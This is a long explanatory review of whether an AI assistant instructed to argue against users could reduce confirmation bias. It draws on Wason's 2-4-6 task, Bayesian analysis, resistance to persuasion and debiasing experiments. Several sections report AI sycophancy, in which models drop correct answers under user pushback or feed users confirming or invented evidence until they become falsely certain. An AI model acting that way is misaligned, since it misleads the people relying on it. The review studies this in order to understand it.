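# Can a deliberately contrarian AI assistant counter confirmation bias without provoking resistance?

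## What confirmation bias, contrarian assistants and resistance are

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since about 1960. The obvious remedy is another person willing to argue the other side, and chatbots make that kind of opposition easy to provide. A contrarian assistant is an AI assistant instructed to argue against the user's stated view, whatever it is. It would show people evidence they had neglected every time they voiced an opinion. Whether this would help depends on how they respond. They may resist by holding their view more firmly, taking offence, no longer believing the assistant or ending the conversation.

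The question arises now because today's assistants are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating the user when the facts do not warrant it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Fanous and colleagues on medical and mathematical questions, in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people tend to give higher marks to answers that agree with them.

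### Search, interpretation and recall

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the experimental literature, uses the term only for building a one-sided case without noticing. People do this even on questions where they have nothing at stake. The term excludes a defence lawyer's case, which is one-sided on purpose. The bias can enter at three points.

Biased search affects which evidence a person looks for. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy may search for "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would return a fairer sample. People can do the same with chatbots. In *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, Du (2025) gives the example of a user who asks why some theory is definitely true. The chatbot may accept the premise and supply reasons.

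Biased interpretation affects how people judge evidence they already have. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. Each side judged the study it agreed with to be the better research. The experimenters had swapped the two studies' methods for some participants, so the quality of the methods could not explain this.

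Bias can also enter later, when people recall evidence. Nickerson describes work by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered their own theory. In other experiments, people asked about a controversial issue mostly gave reasons for their own side, but could give reasons for the other side when asked. That suggests people often lack the motivation, rather than the ability, to think of opposing reasons.

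A contrarian assistant most directly affects a user's search for evidence. It presents counterevidence, meaning facts or arguments against a belief the user holds, without the user having to look for it. It has much less influence on interpretation, because the user can read every counterargument and still find each one weak.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The best-known demonstration of biased search is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. He asked them to discover the rule by writing down other triples, with a reason for each, and told them after each one whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

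One 19-year-old student began with 8-10-12, because two is added each time. It fitted, and so did 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. She announced that the rule was to start with any number and keep adding two, and Wason told her this was wrong. She tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which both fitted, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, which was also wrong. After 3-10-17 and 0-3-6 she proposed that the gaps are equal, which is nearly the same idea. She then tried 12-8-4, her first triple that did not fit, and proposed another version of equal gaps. Finally she wrote 1-4-9, which broke every rule she had proposed. It fitted, and she had the answer after 17 minutes.

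A 25-year-old student found the rule in nine minutes without announcing a wrong one. She also started with even numbers at regular intervals, but then she tried 6-4-2, which didn't fit the rule, and 2-6-8, which did, so the gaps didn't have to be equal. A little later, 1-17-23 also fit, so the numbers didn't have to be even.

She was one of six students whose first announcement was correct. Thirteen made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one never announced a rule. Wason also compared how many triples contradicted a student's stated reasons with how many agreed with them. The six who were right first time produced 1.79 contradicting triples for every agreeing one, compared with 0.24 for the 22 who began with a wrong rule. The 22 also stopped sooner, after fewer than four triples on average, compared with eight for the other six.

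### When testing positive cases is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that Wason's results don't show that people should always try to contradict themselves. They say Wason's students used a positive test strategy, which means examining cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is right. For the hypothesis "increasing by two", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative one. Every triple that increases by two also fits Wason's actual rule, which is that the numbers increase, so positive tests always get a "yes" and can never expose the mistake. The triple 2-4-7 also gets a "yes", which disproves the hypothesis because 2-4-7 doesn't increase by two.

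But this follows from the particular rule Wason chose. Suppose the rule had been "consecutive even numbers". The guess "increasing by two" would then be too broad, and any triple that broke the guess would also break the rule, so negative tests would always get the expected "no". Only a positive test such as 1-3-5 could reveal the error. If the rule had been "three even numbers", either kind of test could reveal the error, since the positive test 1-3-5 would get an unexpected "no" and the negative test 4-6-2 an unexpected "yes".

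People usually cannot know which of these situations they are in. Klayman and Ha show that a positive test is more likely than a negative test to prove a hypothesis wrong when the property is fairly rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. If *p* is the share of all cases that have the property, the positive test is then (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to do so. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a doctor's theory picks out 100 people as ill, 60 of them correctly. Examining the people the theory picks out reveals 40 errors in 100 people, while examining everyone else reveals 40 errors in 900. A positive test is therefore nine times as likely to find an error (0.9/0.1).

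A person can reasonably look for cases that fit a hunch, but it is a mistake to treat a run of "yes" answers as strong support when they would have come even if the hunch were wrong. An assistant can therefore help by supplying the case most likely to prove the user wrong. Contradicting whatever the user says is only a rough way of finding that case.

### Assistants from sycophantic to contrarian

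Contrarian assistants are at one end of a range. Suppose a shop owner writes "Sales fell because of our March price rise" and attaches monthly figures showing that the decline began in January.

| Assistant | Treatment of the user's view | Reply to the shop owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Endorses it, whatever the facts | "You've read this exactly right. The price rise drove people away." |
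| Neutral | Gives information and takes no side | "Sales fell by 12% between January and June. Prices went up in March." |
| Balanced | Sets out the case for and against | "The drop got steeper after March, which points to price. But sales were already slipping in January, which points elsewhere." |
| Corrective | Disagrees only when it judges the user to be wrong | "Sales started falling two months before the price rise, so the rise can't have set it off." |
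| Contrarian | Argues against it, whatever the facts | "I don't think it was price. Slow deliveries or a new competitor would explain this better." |

The corrective and contrarian assistants both disagree here and are easy to confuse. If sales had instead held steady until March and dropped in April, the corrective assistant would accept that price is the likely cause, while the contrarian would keep talking about deliveries.

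The sycophantic reply would also stay the same, although the facts now support it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) handles this problem with simple arithmetic. If a model accepts a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, the paper counts this as sycophancy only if the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested a wrong answer. Otherwise the model may just be bad at arithmetic. The paper treats flattery as a separate behaviour, since a model can praise the user and still correct the subtraction.

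Experimenters' labels do not always match those in the table. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. The neutral assistant presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, so it is balanced in the sense used here. The challenging assistant questions the user's views and offers counterarguments, so it comes close to a contrarian. The "objective" assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is corrective, because it holds its position unless the user brings new evidence or a good reason, but is instructed not to disagree needlessly. The "anti-sycophancy" persona in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) is also corrective, because it corrects false statements and does not give in to social pressure. Findings about corrective assistants apply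 only partly to contrarian ones, because a corrective assistant still agrees with users when they are right.

A corrective assistant also relies on its own judgement, which may have the same bias as the user's. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's task and found that the models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Prompts borrowed from research on people, such as an instruction to try a triple with some opposite feature, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

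### Four forms of resistance

People do not always change their minds when they meet a good argument, and sometimes they actively try not to. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish this motivated resistance from the failure of a badly made message. The book *Resistance and Persuasion* divides resistance into reactance, distrust, scrutiny and inertia, but classifying it by what an experimenter can record is more practical for judging an assistant that disagrees. This gives four outcomes.

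A correction **backfires** if it leaves people more convinced of the claim it was meant to correct than they would have been without it. Measuring this requires a comparison group that never saw the correction, because beliefs also change for other reasons. If a user is 70% sure of something before and after an argument with an assistant, and would have been 70% sure without it, the assistant has failed to persuade the user, but its argument hasn't backfired.

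**Reactance** is the motivation to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to decide. According to *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, the psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, assumed that people believe they are free to act in certain ways and that a threat to one of these freedoms often moves them to restore it. These freedoms include holding opinions, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* treats attempted persuasion as a threat in itself. A person can restore the freedom by keeping the opinion under attack or by moving further from the advice. Fransen and colleagues add that a message can cause reactance even when it does not contradict the person's beliefs, or when it is in their interest, so pressure alone may be enough.

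Researchers usually measure reactance with questionnaires. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured perceived threat with items such as whether the message "tried to make a decision for me". Its reactance score was the average of other items, on whether the message made viewers irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly negative. None of these items measured whether viewers came to believe the message.

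**Source discounting** means giving counterevidence less weight because its source seems biased or insincere. Experimenters can measure it by asking people how much they trust a source, or by attributing the same argument to different sources and comparing its effect. Fransen and colleagues describe attacks on the source as a low-effort substitute for counterargument, because a person only has to consider who is speaking. A contrarian assistant makes this easy, since the user can dismiss its argument unread on the grounds that it would have disagreed with anything.

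**Exit** is ending a conversation with an assistant because it disagrees, or choosing another assistant for that reason. People avoid advertising in similar ways, by changing channel or crossing the street to dodge a salesperson. Exit can be observed in behaviour, such as which assistant people choose. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Dropout can be a cruder sign of exit. Batista and Griffiths ran a version of Wason's task in which a chatbot supplied the triples. Of the participants who received random triples that fitted the rule, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8% of those whose chatbot supplied triples that confirmed their guesses. Some may have left in irritation and others because they no longer had a guess worth rating, but the figures don't distinguish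 between these reasons.

An assistant can avoid one of these outcomes and still provoke another. A user might concede the point but resent being lectured and switch to a more agreeable product, which is reactance and exit without backfire. Another might enjoy the arguments and return every day, despite having decided long ago that the assistant's objections are insincere. A gentler tone might prevent the first user's anger without reducing the second user's distrust.

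This matters for interpreting the experiments because most of them record only one or two of the four. It matters especially for exit, because a study that pays people to finish a conversation can measure their beliefs and annoyance quite well but removes most of the temptation to leave. Outside the laboratory, users who leave early don't hear the assistant's remaining objections.

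## What can be learned from an adviser that always disagrees

A user who keeps listening to a contrarian assistant's objections still has to decide how much weight to give them. Probability theory offers a standard for that decision. It shows how much an ideal reasoner could learn from the assistant, though it can't predict what real users will do. It also helps distinguish users who dismiss objections out of stubbornness from those who have good reason to dismiss them.

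### Disagreement that carries no information

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. A person who is 70% sure of a claim gives it odds of 7 to 3. New evidence multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

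*odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)*

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that a used car is sound. She asks an honest mechanic, who advises against 20% of sound cars and 80% of faulty ones. If he advises against this car, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, or 1/4. Her odds fall from 7:3 to 7:12, so she should be about 37% sure (7/19) that the car is sound.

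Suppose she had asked a contrarian assistant instead. It argues against every car its user likes, so it has a 100% chance of disagreeing whether or not the car is sound. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should stay 70% sure. A sycophantic assistant's approval is uninformative for the same reason.

The buyer can still learn something from the contrarian's arguments. Suppose it reads each car's service records and finds a strong objection, such as a missing year of maintenance, for 30% of sound cars and 60% of faulty ones. For the rest, it offers a weak objection, perhaps that the colour will make the car hard to resell.

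| What she hears | Chance if sound | Chance if faulty | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanic advises against the car | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | 37% |
| The mechanic approves of it | 80% | 20% | 4 | 90% |
| The contrarian disagrees | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |
| The contrarian's objection is strong | 30% | 60% | 1/2 | 54% |
| The contrarian's objection is weak | 70% | 40% | 7/4 | 80% |

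A weak objection makes her more confident that the car is sound, because the assistant is more likely to raise one when that is true. It searched the records for problems, and the worst one it found was the colour.

With these numbers, she will hear a weak objection 61% of the time, so talking to the contrarian will usually make her more confident. That isn't a flaw, because her belief that the car is sound still tends to move in the right direction, ending at 72% on average when the car is sound and 64% when it is faulty. The mechanic's verdict, even without a reason, separates the two cases much better, with averages of 80% and 48%.

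### When a poor objection should raise confidence

Growing more confident after hearing a poor objection can therefore be rational. An experimenter who compared the woman with someone who never heard the objection would record a backfire effect, even though she had reasoned correctly.

Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that this should happen only when listeners expect a speaker to present the strongest evidence available. They tested their account with a game in which two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wants the judge to decide that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wants the opposite. Each may show the judge one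 stick. If the contestant arguing for the higher average shows a six-inch stick, the judge may suspect that the others are shorter.

The 723 participants first said which sticks they expected each contestant to show, then played the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, they moved against the contestant who had shown it, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others stayed at 50.1. The experimenters measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

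A user should treat a contrarian's weak objection as evidence for her view only if she thinks the assistant has searched properly and chosen its best point. The assistant must also stick to the facts. If it would invent a missing year of maintenance for any used car, strong objections are equally likely for sound and faulty cars, so hearing one should not change her opinion of the car.

She must also be able to recognise a strong objection. If she dismisses every objection as weak, her judgement of weakness carries no information, and she should stay at 70%. If she still updates by the amounts in the table, she will go from 70% to 93% after three conversations about the car, without any real evidence. This is confirmation bias in interpretation, and an observer could not distinguish it from the rational response.

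### Evidence selected to fit or oppose a guess

Assistants also influence beliefs by choosing which facts to show. Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who has seen some data, guesses which of the still plausible explanations is true, and tells a chatbot her guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and supplies examples from the real process. As these accumulate, the user's belief converges on the true explanation, provided it is among those she considers. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that the guess would predict. The user mistakes these for independent evidence, though she applies Bayes' theorem to them correctly.

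Write *p*(*h* | *d*₀) for the user's belief in an explanation *h* after the initial data *d*₀, and *d*₁ for the chatbot's example. If one averages over the guesses that users might voice and the examples they would then receive, the result is

*E*[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The examples appear exactly as often as the users' own beliefs predicted, so on average they cannot shift those beliefs. As a group, the users get no closer to the truth. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit her own guess and becomes more certain of it, even if she has no confirmation bias.

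Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with their version of Wason's number task. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, supplied the triples after the opening 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot had hidden instructions to respond in one of five ways.

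| Feedback | What the chatbot did, for example after the guess "increases by two" | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gave a triple of even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave a triple that fitted the rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about triples | 11.8% |
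| Confirming | Gave a triple that fitted both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the task with no instruction about how to choose triples | 5.9% |

Between the first and last rounds, confirming feedback raised confidence by an average of 9.5 points, and the default chatbot raised it by 5.4. Disconfirming feedback lowered it by 20.6 points, and random triples lowered it by 56.8. The agreeable chatbot's effect fell between the extremes. The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess.

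The disconfirming chatbot comes closest to a contrarian, and it was better at reducing confidence than at helping people find the answer. People using it found the rule 5.7 percentage points more often than those using the confirming chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = .143). They found it 8.2 points more often than those using the default chatbot, which only just passed the planned one-sided test (*p* = .043). The loss of confidence was still useful because it left fewer people sure of something false. Among people who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points with disconfirming feedback and rose by 10.5 with confirming feedback.

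Random triples probably worked better because they did not depend on the guess. The triple 2-8-14 refutes "increases by two" but suggests another narrow guess, that the gaps are equal. A triple such as 14-2-8 would refute both guesses and the idea that the numbers must increase. An assistant that challenges only the user's current view can lead her from one mistake to a similar one.

The experiment also made opposition easier to accept than it would be in ordinary life. The chatbot knew the true rule, so every disconfirming triple was sound evidence, whereas a real contrarian often has to argue without knowing the answer. Participants could not dispute whether 2-8-14 fitted the rule, and few people are strongly attached to a hypothesis about even numbers. Participants also had no warning that the chatbot would oppose them, so they had little reason to discount its evidence.

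Longer conversations let these effects build up. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100-round conversations about a claim that the user at first thinks equally likely to be true or false. In each round, the user gives an opinion and the chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever evidence, real or invented, best supports the user's opinion.

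Among users who believed the chatbot was impartial, almost none became 99% sure of the falsehood if it really was impartial, but half did if it was always sycophantic. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence made this rarer but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning users also helped, because they then worked out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. When it flattered them nearly every time, they ignored it and stayed about 50% sure. They would have the same reason to ignore the mere fact that a known contrarian disagreed with them.

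Chandra and colleagues did not simulate a contrarian chatbot, but reversing their chatbot's rule shows how one would affect a user who didn't know the rule. Suppose that in each round the chatbot has two pieces of true evidence and reports one, choosing a piece that contradicts the opinion the user has just voiced whenever it can. Both pieces favour the truth in 36% of rounds and both oppose it in 16%, so the chatbot has a choice in the other 48%. As the user becomes surer of the truth, she voices it more often, and the chatbot more often chooses evidence against it. The reported evidence is evenly balanced when she is about 71% sure, so she would rarely become certain of either the truth or the falsehood. A user who knew the rule could learn more, because whenever the chatbot failed to contradict her, she could infer that both pieces of evidence supported her opinion.

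### How well people judge arguments against them

All of this assumes that users can tell a strong objection from a weak one. According to one theory, they should be fairly good at it. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts at persuasion. Someone who wants to persuade needs arguments for her own side, so we should expect confirmation bias when people produce arguments. A listener who wants to be well informed needs to accept good arguments and reject bad ones, so people should be less biased when they evaluate arguments.

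Their best evidence comes from groups working on another of Wason's puzzles, in which people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about what is printed on them. About 10% of people solve it alone, compared with 80% in some experiments where groups discussed it. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after an argument had thoroughly convinced them, so they were not just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest.

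Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, more directly tested the difference between producing and evaluating arguments. They asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers, and then to reconsider each problem in light of an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. For four problems, the experimenters had written the explanation. For the fifth, they presented each participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told participants they had originally given a different answer.

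Just over half said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and the main analysis leaves them out. The remaining 108 rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, and the share giving the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. Loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs may explain some of the rejections, but it doesn't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Still, they were only about 1.7 times as likely to accept a valid argument (59%) as an invalid one (34%).

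The theory predicts that an artificial opponent can persuade people who do not trust it, provided its arguments start from premises they already accept or can check. The woman buying the car can look for the missing year of maintenance herself, even if she thinks the assistant is insincere, but she would have to take its word for a statistic about the model's engine failures. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works, so users may underestimate how much a contrarian assistant could help them.

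The theory predicts worse results for opinions that people want to defend. In the death penalty experiment, participants judged the study they disagreed with more harshly, which seems to contradict the claim that people evaluate arguments fairly. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion and were producing rebuttals. That is plausible, but it makes the theory less reassuring, because a contrarian assistant objects after its user has stated an opinion. They also cite political research in which the most knowledgeable people were the most likely to become more extreme after reading opposing arguments, because they could find more faults in them.

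The theory also gives reason to expect less from a contrarian than from a sincere opponent. In Mercier and Sperber's account, argument works best between people who disagree but share an interest in the truth. Each can argue only for their own side, because the other will test the argument and accept it if it is good. A contrarian finds objections that the user would have missed, but it never concedes, so she cannot learn from its reaction whether her reply was good.

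## Experiments that teach or prompt people to consider the opposite

A contrarian assistant supplies objections to people's views, while psychologists have spent more than forty years trying to get people to look for objections themselves. This is a form of debiasing, which means any training, prompt or procedure intended to reduce a systematic error of judgement. If a short instruction or an hour of training worked reliably, an assistant could deliver that instead of arguing with users.

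### The 1984 instruction

The best-known instruction comes from a follow-up to the 1979 death penalty experiment, in which supporters and opponents each favoured the study that agreed with their view. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) showed new participants the same kind of evidence. They asked some to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to check, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if the result had been the opposite.

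People asked to be fair still favoured the study on their own side, and their opinions still moved further apart. People who imagined the opposite result rated the two studies much more evenly, and their opinions did not move further apart.

Asking people to consider the opposite gives them a more specific task than asking them to be fair. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that states with the penalty have more murders than neighbouring states without it. She objects that neighbouring states differ in too many ways to compare. She will probably think this objection is fair, so being told to be fair gives her no reason to reconsider it. If she imagines the same comparison showing fewer murders in the states with the penalty, she may notice that she would have accepted it.

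A second experiment applied the idea to how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments prompted people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both had the same outcome, although Lord and colleagues divided only 150 participants among all their conditions. The comparison with the fairness instruction also helps to rule out the possibility that participants were trying to please the experimenters. If they were, the fairness instruction should have worked at least as well, because a request to be unbiased makes the desired behaviour more obvious.

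### Later tests of the instruction

Later researchers have mostly tried the idea on new tasks instead of repeating the original experiments. One such task involves anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), argue that this happens because the number brings to mind facts that fit it. They asked car experts to value a used car after suggesting a price, and found that the suggestion had less influence on experts who first listed arguments against it. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that instructions to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis reduced the share of people showing one-sided reasoning from 50% to 27.5%.

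Other results are weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people who had seen a supplier's high past rating put their chance of using it again at 73.5%, while those who had also considered the opposite put it at 68.2%. Considering the opposite also lowered ratings of the supplier's costs by about a third of a standard deviation, but left ratings of its service unchanged. Both reductions are significant only on one-sided tests.

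The clearest failure concerns police work. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people rated how likely an innocent suspect was to be guilty. Some were told to try to prove their own belief wrong, some to concentrate on the evidence instead of the suspect, and some to do both. None of these groups judged the suspect more accurately, though most participants passed checks that they had taken in the instructions. The researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief to weaken an established bias, but the 1984 instruction was also brief. It may have helped more because it told people exactly which comparison to make, whereas "try to prove yourself wrong" leaves them to work out how.

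According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of the field, people who consider an opposing possibility may settle halfway between it and their original view, or feel less certain and move towards the middle. That looks like an improvement when the experimenter measures how evenly people treat two death penalty studies, but it would make someone less accurate if her original opinion was right. The police experiment had a correct answer, so becoming more moderate was not enough to count as success.

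### Training with games and videos

An instruction to consider the opposite helps only if somebody gives it at the right moment. Training would be more useful if people kept the habit afterwards. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), funded by the research agency that serves US intelligence, tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed a single laboratory session. Of these, 83 watched a half-hour video that explained confirmation bias and two other biases, acted out examples and suggested remedies such as considering alternative explanations.

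The other 160 spent about an hour playing a detective game called *Missing*, in which they searched for a vanished neighbour and decided how to test their suspicions. After each level they saw how biased their choices had been, then practised on new problems with immediate feedback on their answers.

Everyone took tests of bias before and after the session, and 196 people took another online eight weeks later. The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations immediately and 0.58 after eight weeks, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for the video. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But the video taught people more about bias. Straight afterwards, its viewers scored 69 out of 100 on recognising the different biases and telling them apart, against 59 for the players.

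The tests covered six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. Eight weeks later, players had also improved on the three it didn't teach, by 0.65 standard deviations. This is good evidence that they hadn't just memorised answers to familiar puzzles.

However, the experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. A later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues suggests that it did. Participants who watched a video unrelated to bias also became less biased over eight weeks, though they improved less than those who played a debiasing game (described in a review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*).

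### Transfer to an unannounced business case

People taking a test of bias know that their reasoning is being examined. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training would help when nothing reminded people of it. They offered the training game *Missing* to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, as a way to improve managerial decisions. The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody connected the two. Some students happened to play before the case, and others were due to play after it.

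The case puts each student in charge of a motor racing team that must decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. Racing pays well if the engine is likely to hold. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

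Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 19%. The published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, reports the 19% figure, but an earlier manuscript gave 29%, which does not fit the data. The effect did not clearly fade with time. Of the students trained up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of the 57 trained 43 to 52 days earlier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

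The students chose their own training sessions, so this was not a randomised experiment, and better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier dates. The trained students did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that self-selection explains the result. The effect remained after they adjusted for grades, test scores and experience, and it also held among the 50 students who played within a day of the case. In that group, 50% of the students who had already trained chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who had not. Students who booked almost the same date should be fairly alike, though a group of 50 gives only a rough estimate.

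A harder problem is that withdrawing was always the right answer, so training that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, and when the researchers controlled for confidence, the effect of training only just remained significant (*p* = .047). A second case in which the tempting option was correct would have separated better reasoning from general caution.

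Korteling and colleagues suspect that students learned only to look for disconfirming evidence when someone presents a hypothesis to test, which might not reduce other forms of confirmation bias. A student could spot the missing graph and still dismiss every article that criticised her political party.

In their written answers, trained students gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 versus 2.07. They gave only slightly more reasons against it (1.23 versus 1.08), a difference that could be due to chance. The training seems to have reduced one-sided support more than it added objections. A contrarian assistant, by contrast, adds objections and leaves the user's own reasons untouched, or even provokes her into thinking of more. The evidence from the written answers is only suggestive, because students may have written their reasons to justify a decision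 they had already made.

### What reviews find on retention and transfer

The newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging than these two studies. It covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced bias of all kinds by 0.26 standard deviations compared with a control group, a small effect. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own methods. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the review, the researchers say that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". Students could understand it and still look for information they agreed with. Games, practice and immediate feedback produced better results.

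Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, along with a group of master's students. The session, about 40 minutes long, combined a lecture with the racing case. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on general ones. But they were retested on the same day, and the study had no untrained group for comparison. Even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions.

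In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), software designers and students attended a workshop on several biases, and confirmation bias was the only one that did not fall significantly. The practising designers were more biased than the students, and attachment to an existing design seemed to influence them strongly. The risk analysts, by contrast, were less biased than their students. This may be because they were answering test questions about floods and nuclear safety, while the designers had their own solutions to protect. If so, tests with neutral puzzles will overstate how well debiasing works on opinions people care about.

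There is little evidence on whether the effects of training last. Korteling and colleagues searched the literature and found only 12 articles that had tested people at least two weeks after training. Eleven of these were about games or videos, many of which were made for the same purpose and targeted the same few biases. The longest follow-ups that still found a benefit took place 12 weeks after training. In three of the studies, training videos did not reduce confirmation bias.

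Only the racing case met the reviewers' standard for transfer to a realistic new problem, and they concluded that there was not enough evidence to expect substantially better decisions in real life. They misread the 19% as the share of students who benefited. The difference was 13.4 percentage points, so training changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight, which further justifies their caution.

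Longer courses might do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) compared students who spent a semester learning and practising rules of reasoning with students in other philosophy classes. The trained students were less biased by more than 0.8 standard deviations on most of the errors covered, and the advantage lasted up to 16 months. They were no better at avoiding the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. Chatbot users are unlikely to spend as much time on training as these students did.

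### Accountability and the premortem

An organisation can hold people accountable instead of changing how they think. People who are accountable expect to justify their judgements to someone else afterwards. Zenker (2018) counts higher courts' review of legal decisions as an example.

It matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. In an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence from a murder case and judged the defendant's guilt. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence made no difference, presumably because they had already formed an impression.

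Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people more self-critical. People need to know that they will have to justify their opinion before they form it, because once they have committed themselves, they can spend their effort on defending what they said. They should not know what the audience thinks, or they can drift towards its opinion. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and take an interest in how they reached the judgement.

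By these standards, a contrarian assistant is a poor audience, because it challenges the user after she has stated her opinion and she knows in advance that it will take the other side. An assistant would come closer to the conditions that help if it told her at the start that it would ask how she reached her conclusion, provided people feel answerable to software at all.

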